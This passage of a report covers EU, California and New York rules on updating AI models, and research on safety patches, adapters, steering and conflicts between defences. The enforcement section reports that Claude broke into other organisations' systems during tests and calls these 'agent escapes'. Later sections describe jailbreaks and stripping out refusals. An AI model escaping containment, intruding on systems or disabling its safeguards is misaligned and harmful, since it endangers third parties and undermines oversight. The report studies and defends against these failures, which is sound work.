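Now suppose the supplier trains the model on another 6 trillion tokens of medical text. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, which is 40% of the original total. That presumably makes the supplier a provider. Its duties cover only the modification, so it would document the medical training but not the original developer's work.

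If the original developer made the same two changes, each would produce a version of its existing model, and the developer would update its documentation each time. For a model with systemic risk, a signatory would also consider how each change affected its case that the risk was acceptable, however much computing the change took.

The one-third rule is easy to apply but measures risk poorly. Ten examples were enough to undo unlearning in Łucki and colleagues' tests, so a company could remove an important protection with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make it a provider. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but it chose a threshold that companies can check, and most of them will stay well below it.

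The limit can be much lower for a modifier that cannot estimate how much compute the original model took. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, such a modifier uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the limit for a model with systemic risk. For a model the size of Grok 4, a company that knows the original figure can use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations before the presumption applies, while one that does not can use only 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a fiftieth as many. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to look for an estimate.

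### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A small filter update would not normally count as a substantial modification. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit.

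New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the EU code's, except for disruption of critical infrastructure. However, California and New York define reportable incidents more narrowly. The code also goes further after release, because its signatories must reassess a model when new evidence weakens the case for its safety, even if the model has not changed.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

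Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (AWP). The 3% maximum applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

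The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate its model.

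The Commission then turned to the summer's security incidents. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, these included three cases in which Anthropic's Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a French news report, explains that a testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and sent further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

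Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This seriously weakens any reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, because a company with poor monitoring can meet the deadline and still report months after the harm. The code addresses this only indirectly, by also requiring monitoring.

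Both companies replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. But the duty to assess systemic risk, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a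 failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies' position would be weaker if a model involved was already on the market during the test.

Even a successful case would clarify little about updates to deployed models, because the incidents happened in testing. It would mainly establish how carefully a developer must contain a model before and between releases.

### Has the law changed any safeguards?

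In the available evidence, no developer says it made a safety update because of the AI Act. The updates in the earlier cases had other causes, such as attacks, faulty updates and the US export-control directive.

Governments can force developers to act quickly, as the US directive and Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT did, but in both cases the service was unavailable until the company responded. The AI Office can also restrict a model's availability, which is its strongest means of forcing an update, but so far it has only asked questions.

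The Act has had a clearer effect on written commitments, including OpenAI's governance framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and also on SB 53. Such commitments could lead to later updates, but a company can also describe a repair as compliance when it would have made it anyway.

The lack of a documented example is weak evidence that the Act has no effect. The Commission had held enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026, and a developer could have strengthened a safeguard before release without saying why. Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers have asked EU leaders to give regulators the means to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

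The AI Office may already have better evidence, because each updated Model Report must include a changelog describing how and why the report changed. A changelog could show that a required assessment found an unacceptable risk and that the developer then changed its safeguards. Signatories send the full reports to the AI Office but need only publish summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

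## Safety policy patches: adding a small fix to an unchanged model

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to keep reducing risks after release, but a fix has to reach the copies people use. This is harder when customers run the model on their own computers. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending these customers a small file between major versions, as software companies do. The researchers, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, call it a safety policy patch. The customer loads it alongside the model, whose weights stay the same.

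### Fifty vectors before the user's text

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The patch consists of 50 such vectors, which the customer's software places before the user's text. The model then processes the patch as if the conversation began with 50 extra tokens.

This resembles a system prompt, but the vectors do not have to match any words, so training can set them to whatever values best produce the answers the developer wants.

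The patch for Llama-2-7B contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers. The model has about 6.74 billion weights, so the patch adds 0.003%, as Arif and colleagues claim. At four bytes each, the numbers take up about 0.8 megabytes. The reported file is 4.71 megabytes, so it presumably contains other data too. The full model takes up 13 gigabytes.

To train the patch, the developer needs the weights of the model it is repairing, and to install it, the customer needs software that accepts vectors as well as text. Arif and colleagues describe the patch as friendly to black-box use, meaning use without access to a model's internals, but that is true only of the safer model that supplies the training examples. Each patch also fits only one model, so a developer with several models needs a patch for each, though it can train them all on answers from the same safer model.

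### Imitation, then preference

Training starts with two models, the original one and a safer one. The developer collects the safer model's answers to a set of prompts and adjusts the patch so that the original model becomes more likely to give the same answers. The loss for this stage is

L_SFT(P) = −Σ log π(y*ₜ | P, x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

where P is the patch, x is the prompt and y*ₜ is the safer model's token at position t. The function π is the probability that the original model gives to that token after reading the patch, the prompt and the answer so far. The sum covers every token of every answer. Only P changes during training.

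Imitation teaches the model what a safe answer looks like, but not to prefer it to an unsafe one. The next stage therefore uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example pairs a preferred answer from the safer model, y_w, with a rejected answer from the original model, y_l. The loss is

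L_DPO(P) = −E[ log σ(β × r) ]

r = log( π_P(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − log( π_P(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) )

Here π_P is the probability of an answer with the patch, and π₀ is its probability without the patch. E averages over the training pairs, and σ is the same function as in NPO, the unlearning method described earlier. The loss falls when the patch raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that dividing by the original probabilities constrains how far training moves the model. NPO uses only the term for the rejected answer.

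Before the patch has any effect, r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the patch then makes the preferred answer four times as probable and the rejected one a quarter as probable, r rises to log 16, or about 2.77. With β = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the loss falls to 0.56. This is still well above zero, so training continues to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

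The developer filters the pairs with a risk score S, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 1:

|S(y_l) − S(y_w)| > margin

S(y_w) < limit

The margin filter removes pairs in which the two answers are about equally risky, and the limit filter removes pairs in which the preferred answer is too risky. For toxicity, the margin was 0.3 and the limit 0.5. As written, the margin filter has a small flaw, because it uses the absolute difference between the two scores and so doesn't check which answer is worse. A pair with a preferred answer at 0.45 and a rejected one at 0.10 would pass both filters and train the model in the wrong direction. This was probably rare, since the preferred answer was the least toxic of 25 attempts, but removing the absolute value signs would prevent it.

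Both stages were necessary. Imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, while DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

### Toxicity, bias and harmful requests

To measure toxicity, Arif and colleagues generated 25 answers to each of 120 prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer. This is a strict measure, because if each answer had an independent one-in-six chance of being toxic, the rate would be 99%. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, and a rise usually means less fluent text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

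| Model | Toxic rate, before and after | Toxic rate of the safer model | Perplexity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% and 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.7 and 10.9 | 45.7% and 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% and 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 and 14.4 | 66.0% and 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% and 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.1 and 12.6 | 49.4% and 44.0% |

The patches greatly reduced toxicity, including on a set of prompts from a different source. They worked far better than the written instruction "Generate safe responses", which left Llama-2-7B with a toxic rate of 83.1%. But a carefully written system prompt would have been a fairer comparison for 50 trained vectors than a three-word instruction. The patch also lowered Aya-23's general knowledge score by more than five points.

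The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate experiment on combining patches, Llama-2-7B with only its toxicity patch had a different toxic rate, 43%, even though both experiments used the same number of prompts and answers. Arif and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The bias tests used prompts about people and their work. The patches almost eliminated gendered words such as "he" and "she" from the answers of all three models tested. A measure of the models' underlying preference for one gender improved less evenly. It fell from 0.64 to 0.26 for Vicuna-7B but only from 0.45 to 0.43 for Vicuna-13B. In the published examples, patched Vicuna-7B described two friends, one who liked grey and one who liked collecting, in nearly identical sentences. Neither the bias scores nor perplexity would detect this loss of variety.

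To test patches for harmful requests, Arif and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to be overly compliant and then patched them. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, the attack success rate fell from 68–70% to zero for all three models. With no failures in 320 requests, the true rate on similar requests could still be nearly 1%. The same classifier selected the training pairs and judged the final answers, so the patches may have learned errors that the test could not detect.

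More seriously, Arif and colleagues report no tests on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would also have scored zero. The paper also has a reporting problem, because each patched model's perplexity matches that of its safer model to four decimal places, even though the two models' published sample answers differ slightly in wording.

The patches also resisted three kinds of jailbreak, which used a language model to rewrite requests, added strings of characters, or applied published templates. On 100 harmful requests, each kind succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones. However, the rewriting attack was limited to five queries per request, so its failure is only weak evidence that the patches would resist a more persistent attacker.

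Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 96 for the fine-tuning that had produced the safer version of Llama-2-7B. The 1.7 hours exclude the time needed to train the safer model that the patch depends on. That model does not have to be related to the one being patched. Patches for Llama-2 worked better when Aya-23 or Llama-3 supplied the safe answers than when the safer version of Llama-2 did.

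### What happens when patches are combined

A separate patch for each fault would make a fix easier to withdraw. A customer could drop one patch and keep the others, whereas OpenAI lost useful changes when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. This works only if the patches do not interfere with one another.

Arif and colleagues tried three ways to combine patches for Llama-2-7B. They averaged the numbers in separately trained patches, added a new patch to a fixed earlier one (stacking), or trained the same patch on one problem after another (sequential training). For the last two methods, they also mixed examples from earlier problems into later training to limit forgetting. The bias score in the table is the share of answers with gendered words.

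| Method | Toxic rate, two problems | Bias score, two problems | Toxic rate, three problems | Harmful requests answered safely, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 | 100% | 10% |
| Averaging | 100% | 0.60 | 99% | 8% |
| Stacking | 83% | 0.15 | 93% | 100% |
| Sequential training | 58% | 0.03 | 85% | 94% |

Averaging destroyed nearly all the protection. The other methods handled the newest problem well but lost much of the earlier protection against toxicity, and adding a third problem increased that loss. Arif and colleagues conclude that simple concatenation combines specialist patches, but their stacking results, in which the model reads one patch after the other, contradict this. A developer could use such a patch for one urgent fault, but should not expect to build up a year's worth of fixes this way.

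### Adapters and weight differences

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes what happens inside the model. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If the rank is 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers. A customer can load the adapter as a separate file and unload it later, or merge it into the weights.

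In Arif and colleagues' toxicity test, a rank-16 adapter cut average toxicity by 73% and the prefix cut it by 69%, but the adapter had nearly 200 times as many parameters. The adapter also slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. Merging the adapter into the model would remove that delay, so speed is a weaker argument for the prefix than it appears.

The strength of a safety adapter can also vary by prompt. In *CLEAR* (2026), a gate rates the risk of each prompt and sets the adapter's strength accordingly, so that responses to harmless prompts stay close to the original model's. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that merging adapters can make a model unsafe even when each adapter seems safe on its own.

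Task arithmetic works directly with the differences between two sets of weights. As *WAQS* (2026) explains, a developer subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, and can then add the result to a model or subtract it. For safety, the developer can deliberately make an unsafe copy and use the difference:

repaired weights = current weights + γ × (safe weights − unsafe weights)

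where γ sets the strength of the repair. This needs no further training for each customer, but the stored difference can be as large as the model itself.

Adding the same fixed difference in weights does not repair every customer's model equally well. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model without receiving its weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three harmful data sets, of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. After repair with RESTA, a task arithmetic method, the model trained on 100 examples answered 99% of harmful requests safely, but those trained on 500 and 1,000 examples answered only 15% and 8% safely.

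Li and colleagues instead trained a LoRA patch by repeatedly damaging a copy of the model a little more, each time adjusting the patch to restore the copy's refusals. The provider adds the same patch to every customer's model. Patched models gave safe answers to 100% of requests after training on each of the three data sets. Their accuracy on summarising, database queries and mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' accuracy. These tasks provide little evidence about whether the patched models refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

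### Steering the model's internal activity

Activation steering changes the numbers that pass through the model as it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector at one or more layers. The developer can find this vector by comparing the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Whoever runs the model can switch steering off at any time, but steering requires software that can access the model's internal layers.

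*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how precisely such repairs work. It collected requests that had produced harmful answers and generated 29 similar prompts for each. Nineteen of these kept the harmful purpose in different wording, and the other ten were harmless but shared either the original request's structure or its alarming words.

CAST, a method that steers a model only when the model's activity matches a certain pattern, raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of the harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%. But the share of similar, harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. A cruder method, which steers on every prompt, left Gemma-3-4B answering just 28.4% of the harmless prompts. Arif and colleagues did not test harmless requests, and these results make that omission more worrying, because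 a model can refuse many harmless requests while its MMLU score barely changes.

Some methods did better. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, AlphaSteer refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, though the model's MMLU score fell by almost five points. Canesse and colleagues did not test many repairs together, and they leave the question of whether repairs interfere with each other to later work.

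Steering a model for another purpose can also change its safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering against hallucination cut attack success on HarmBench by 39 to 85 points, while steering against sycophancy had small effects in both directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes such shifts to an overlap between the added vector and the direction that controls refusal. Developers may be able to reduce any loss of safety, since *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to learn the part of a vector that weakens safety and remove it.

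### Three repairs on the same models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared RESTA with a steering method called SafetyLock and their own very small adapter. They applied each to eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. Their adapter changes a layer's weights by

ΔW = λ × v(vᵀW)

where v is a safety direction of length 1, taken from the original model. The change multiplies whatever the layer already writes in that direction by 1 + λ and leaves everything else the same. With λ = 0.2, the setting used here, the layer's output along v grows by 20%. Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single chip.

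The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Repair | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock (steering) | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA (task arithmetic) | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Han and Takahashi's adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

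The adapter did best on safety, and RESTA did best on accepting harmless requests. The comparison favours the adapter, because Han and Takahashi derived its direction from other prompts in the same test collections. They also ran all three methods at fixed strengths, which may not be the best ones. Three language models judged the answers and all agreed on only 22.4% of them, so differences of a point or two mean little. The adapter also lowered the overall score of three of the eight models, which the averages don't show.

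The four ways of adding a fix differ in practical terms as well.

| Method | What the developer stores | Who can apply it | How to remove it | How well fixes combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Vectors placed before the text | Anyone running the model with software that accepts vectors | Leave it out | Later patches erased much of the earlier protection |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices for each adapted layer | Anyone who can load adapters or change the weights | Unload it or, after merging, restore the old weights | Adapters that are safe separately can be unsafe together |
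| Task arithmetic | A difference for each weight | Anyone who can change the weights | Subtract it or restore the old weights | Easy to add together, but the effect depends on the model's later training |
| Activation steering | One or more vectors, sometimes with a rule for when to use them | Anyone who can change the model's activity as it runs | Switch it off | Largely untested for many repairs, and vectors can affect refusals unintentionally |

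### Who has to install the patch

A provider that hosts a model can apply any of these fixes for all its users at once, and the users cannot remove them. Li and colleagues assume this arrangement, in which customers never receive the weights or the patch. People who download the weights each decide whether to install a patch and keep it.

Even willing users may not get a patch that works. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 public models derived from four small base models. They measured how closely the refusal direction in some of these derivatives matched the base model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Among the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, the match ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. A close match did not reliably predict whether the adapter would help, so a company would have to test each derivative.

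People who want harmful answers from an open model have no reason to install a safety patch, and can also weaken the model's built-in protection. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which removing a single refusal direction from the weights of Qwen chat models raised attack success on HarmBench to as much as 80%. They warn that publishing their own adapter could help attackers, who could reverse it to weaken refusals, and they plan to control its release.

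The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. *The Open-Weight Problem* calls open-weight models "unmonitorable", unlike models that users reach through a company's service. Rapid response, in which a developer retrains a filter after seeing an attack, cannot begin if the attack happens on a private computer.

One reply is that open models are less dangerous because they are less capable, but this argument is weaker for human misuse than for an AI takeover. *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies it to a takeover, estimating that the best open models trail the closed frontier by about six months, which would give the developers of closed models time to warn others and prepare. The essay considers misuse more troubling. A delay can help hospitals or software companies strengthen their defences, but it does not repair any copy of the model, and a model powerful enough to help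 with a serious attack can still do so after better ones appear.

Supporters of open release have a better case when they point to the risks of central control. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached every ChatGPT user within two days, and the US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone overnight. A hospital running its own copy of a model could have tested the update and refused it, and no provider could have switched its copy off. Published weights also let outsiders develop repairs. Arif and colleagues did this for models that other organisations released, as did Han and Takahashi.

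These benefits go mainly to people who want a safe and dependable model. For them, optional patches can work about as well as ordinary software updates, provided somebody tests each patch on the version they use. Optional patches do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. Before publishing weights, a developer should test the model with every removable safeguard switched off and after trying to remove its refusals, because some users will run it in that state and no later update will reach them.

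## ConflictEval: when a later defence weakens an earlier one

When a developer repairs the same model repeatedly, a later fix can weaken an earlier one. Arif and colleagues saw this happen with their patches, but they combined only three repairs on one model. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Defenses at Odds*. Their test, ConflictEval, applies two defences to a model in turn and measures whether the second weakens the protection gained from the first. They call it a defence conflict when the second defence improves what it targets but weakens the earlier protection.

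### Six defences, two at a time

Two of the six defences, DPO and continuous adversarial training (CAT), reduce harmful answers. CAT slightly distorts the vectors that represent a harmful request and trains the model to respond safely anyway. NPO and RMU protect privacy by making the model forget some of TOFU's invented authors. The last two, Unbias and task arithmetic, reduce stereotyping. Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotyped associations while keeping those that contradict the stereotype. Task arithmetic uses a copy of the model that was deliberately made more biased.

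Meng and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each of the six defences can come first, followed by any of the four that target a different risk. That makes 24 ordered pairs for each model and 144 in all.

To measure how much protection the model loses, they use the Relative Regression Rate:

rate = (first risk after both defences − first risk after the first defence) ÷ (first risk at the start − first risk after the first defence)

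The rate is the risk that returned divided by the reduction that the first defence had achieved. A rate of 0 means that the model kept all the protection from the first defence, and a rate of 1 means that it lost that protection entirely. A negative rate means that the second defence reduced the first risk further.

Llama-3.2-1B began with a safety risk of 0.6535, and DPO lowered it to 0.4670. NPO then cut the privacy risk from 0.7012 to 0.0562, but the safety risk rose to 0.5095. The rate is

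(0.5095 − 0.4670) ÷ (0.6535 − 0.4670) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.1865 ≈ 0.228

so the model lost about 23% of the safety it had gained from DPO. A developer that tested only privacy after the second update would have considered it a great success.

### How often protection was lost

Meng and colleagues found conflicts in 57 of the 144 pairs. The largest losses in the table follow from their published scores.

| What the first defence protected | Pairs with a conflict | Largest share of the first gain lost |
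|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 of 48 | 72% |
| Safety | 18 of 48 | 80% |
| Privacy | 9 of 48 | 12% |

The 57 pairs include every case where the first risk rose, however slightly. In 19 of them the model lost less than 5% of its first gain, which may not matter in practice. But in 25 it lost more than 20%, and in ten more than half.

CAT reduced fairness especially sharply. When it followed either of the two fairness defences, all six models lost between 19% and 72% of their fairness gain. One possible reason is that CAT changed the weights more than the other methods did. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 200 times that of DPO, though learning rates are not fully comparable between methods.

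No pair of defences lowered a model's MMLU score by more than about three points, so a general loss of ability does not explain the conflicts.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from May 2026, reported increased risk in 56 of 144 pairs (38.9%), while the latest version reports it in 57 (39.6%). A more important uncertainty is that Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so repeating it could turn some of the smaller conflicts into small improvements, or the reverse. The study is good evidence that conflicts occur, but much weaker evidence that a particular pair will always conflict.

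### The model and the order both matter

The same two defences can conflict on one model and help each other on another. The table shows the safety risk for each model when NPO followed DPO.

| Model | At the start | After DPO | After DPO and NPO | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.654 | 0.467 | 0.510 | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.705 | 0.529 | 0.409 | −68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.569 | 0.405 | 0.519 | 70% |
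| Gemma-7B | 0.659 | 0.267 | 0.144 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.388 | −48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.681 | 0.553 | 0.545 | −6% |

NPO barely worked on Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the privacy risk only from 0.8171 to 0.8153. An update that changes so little has little chance to do damage, so the result for this model is less reassuring than it looks.

Llama-3.2-1B ended with a much lower safety risk when NPO came before DPO (0.259) than when DPO came first (0.510). Both orders removed nearly all the privacy risk. In practice, developers repair faults in the order in which they appear, so a developer that faces a jailbreak before an erasure request would apply DPO first. If it kept the weights from before both updates, it could go back to them and apply the two defences again in the better order.

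The Relative Regression Rate tracks only the risk that the first defence targeted, so a developer also has to compare the final model with the original on every risk. When Gemma-2-2B was given NPO first and DPO second, it kept all its privacy protection, so there was no conflict. But NPO had raised the safety risk from 0.569 to 0.808, and DPO lowered it only to 0.608, which is still worse than the model with no defences. The conflicting order, DPO then NPO, left a lower safety risk of 0.519.

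### Why a second update can undo the first

Meng and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. For each risk and each layer, they identified a direction in the activity associated with that risk. They then altered the activity of individual layers to find out which changes supported each defence. For one example at one layer, let a be the distance that the first defence moved the activity along the direction, and b the further distance that the second defence moved it. If a and b have opposite signs, the second update has partly reversed the first. Over all examples and relevant layers, their measure of compatibility is

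compatibility = Σ(a × b) ÷ Σ(a²)

If the first defence moved the activity by 2 units in every example and the second moved it back by half a unit, the compatibility is −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25.

ConflictEval examined 11 cases. Compatibility was negative in all eight where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the other three. But its magnitude was a poor guide to how much protection was lost. Gemma-2-2B lost 70% of its safety gain with a compatibility of only −0.05, while Llama-3.2-1B lost 23% with −1.79.

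Meng and colleagues chose the 11 cases from the 144, and they present the reversal as one possible cause among others. In one case, Unbias followed by CAT on Qwen2.5-7B, the two defences depended on entirely different layers, but CAT disturbed the ones Unbias relied on. A developer therefore can't avoid conflicts just by checking that two defences rely on different parts of the model.

### A penalty for moving backwards

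The proposed remedy, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR), adds a penalty to the training of the second defence:

L = L₂ + λ × Σ w × ( Σ [−a × b]₊² ÷ (Σ a² + ε) )

L₂ is the second defence's usual loss, and λ, which was 1 in every experiment, sets the strength of the penalty. The outer sum covers the layers that support the first defence, and the weight w is larger for layers that contributed more. The inner sums cover saved examples of the first risk. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

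If the first defence moved the activity by 2 on a single example and the second moves it by −0.5, then −a × b is 1, and the penalty is 1² ÷ 4, or 0.25. If the second instead moves it by +0.5, −a × b is negative and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore applies when training reverses the first protection, but not when training strengthens it or changes the activity in unrelated directions. The first version of the paper proposed a blunter remedy, in which the second update left the layers with the most conflict frozen.

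Meng and colleagues tested CTDR on six conflicts. The middle columns show how much of the gain from the first defence the model lost, and a negative number means that the gain increased.

| Model | Order | Lost without CTDR | Lost with CTDR | Second gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, RMU | 31% | −5% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, NPO | 23% | −43% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO, NPO | 70% | 0% | 96.9% |
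| Gemma-7B | CAT, NPO | 22% | −44% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO, CAT | 5% | 0% | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unbias, CAT | 53% | −8% | 100.9% |

These are excellent results for a simple change, but they may overstate its benefit. Five of the six were the stronger conflicts among the 11 cases, and large effects selected from single training runs usually shrink when the runs are repeated. Some of the improvement might therefore have appeared without CTDR. Several repeated runs with and without the penalty would show whether it did.

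CTDR is also awkward to apply when the first defence used unlearning to remove personal data. The developer needs examples of the first risk to calculate the penalty, and here those are texts like the ones it agreed to erase. It would have to keep some of them or find harmless substitutes that produce the same internal changes.

### Does any further training have this effect?

The second defence might do damage only because it adds more training. This was plausible, because researchers had known since 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo once through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and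 for Llama-2-7B-Chat it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may lose what it learned in safety training, or training it to be as helpful as possible may weaken its tendency to refuse. They tried to prevent the loss by mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. The share of harmful responses fell to 21.8% with 250 such examples and 19.7% with 500, but was 22.1% with 1,000. The lowest of these rates was still more than three times the original.

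Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the finding led to a great deal of work on protecting models during fine-tuning. One later example is the patch that Li, He and colleagues designed for customers' fine-tuned models. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out that some of the early protections failed against more sophisticated attackers, and argue that developers need guarantees instead of more rules of thumb.

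Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, tested whether ordinary training could explain the side effects of defences. They took four cases in which a single defence had increased a risk it did not target. For each, they trained the original model on school mathematics problems, with the same number of steps, learning rate and batch size as the defence.

| Defence and model | Risk that increased | Change after the defence | Change after mathematics training |
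|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama-3.2-1B | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Unbias, Llama-3.2-1B | Poor judgement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Unbias, Llama-3.1-8B | Poor judgement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Task arithmetic, Gemma-2-2B | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In two of the cases, ordinary training may account for roughly a third or less of the increase in risk. In the other two, it lowered the risk. Something specific to the defences therefore seems to matter as well, though four hand-picked cases can't show how often it does.

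### Side effects of a single defence

The mathematics comparison is part of a larger study called CrossRiskEval. Meng and colleagues compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. They trained 18 of the defended models themselves and took the other 14 from the defence developers' public releases.

Of 166 comparisons on risks that the defence did not target, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The risk rose in 83 of them and fell in 45. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about eight significant results. However, the five runs behind each comparison repeated only the random choices a model makes when it writes an answer, not the training. The statistics therefore show that a particular defended model differs from its original, but not that the same defence would change every model in the same way. NPO,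 for instance, reduced agreement with stereotypes by 23.0% on Llama-3.2-1B but increased it by 13.1% on Gemma-2-2B.

Fairness defences raised other risks most often. In the 18 models trained for the study, they raised another risk 22 times and lowered one 8 times, while safety defences raised one 9 times and lowered one 17 times. ConflictEval also found that fairness gains are the easiest to lose, so a developer should take particular care when updating a fairness defence or any defence combined with one.

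A developer can miss such side effects if its tests are too easy. One defence did not measurably change how often a Mistral model refused direct requests for private information. But it raised the leakage rate by 60.1% when Meng and colleagues prompted the model to complete real email addresses from a public collection of company emails. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same method cut compliance with direct requests by 31.4% but raised leakage by 13.0%. A developer that tested only direct requests would have recorded the Llama result as an improvement in privacy.

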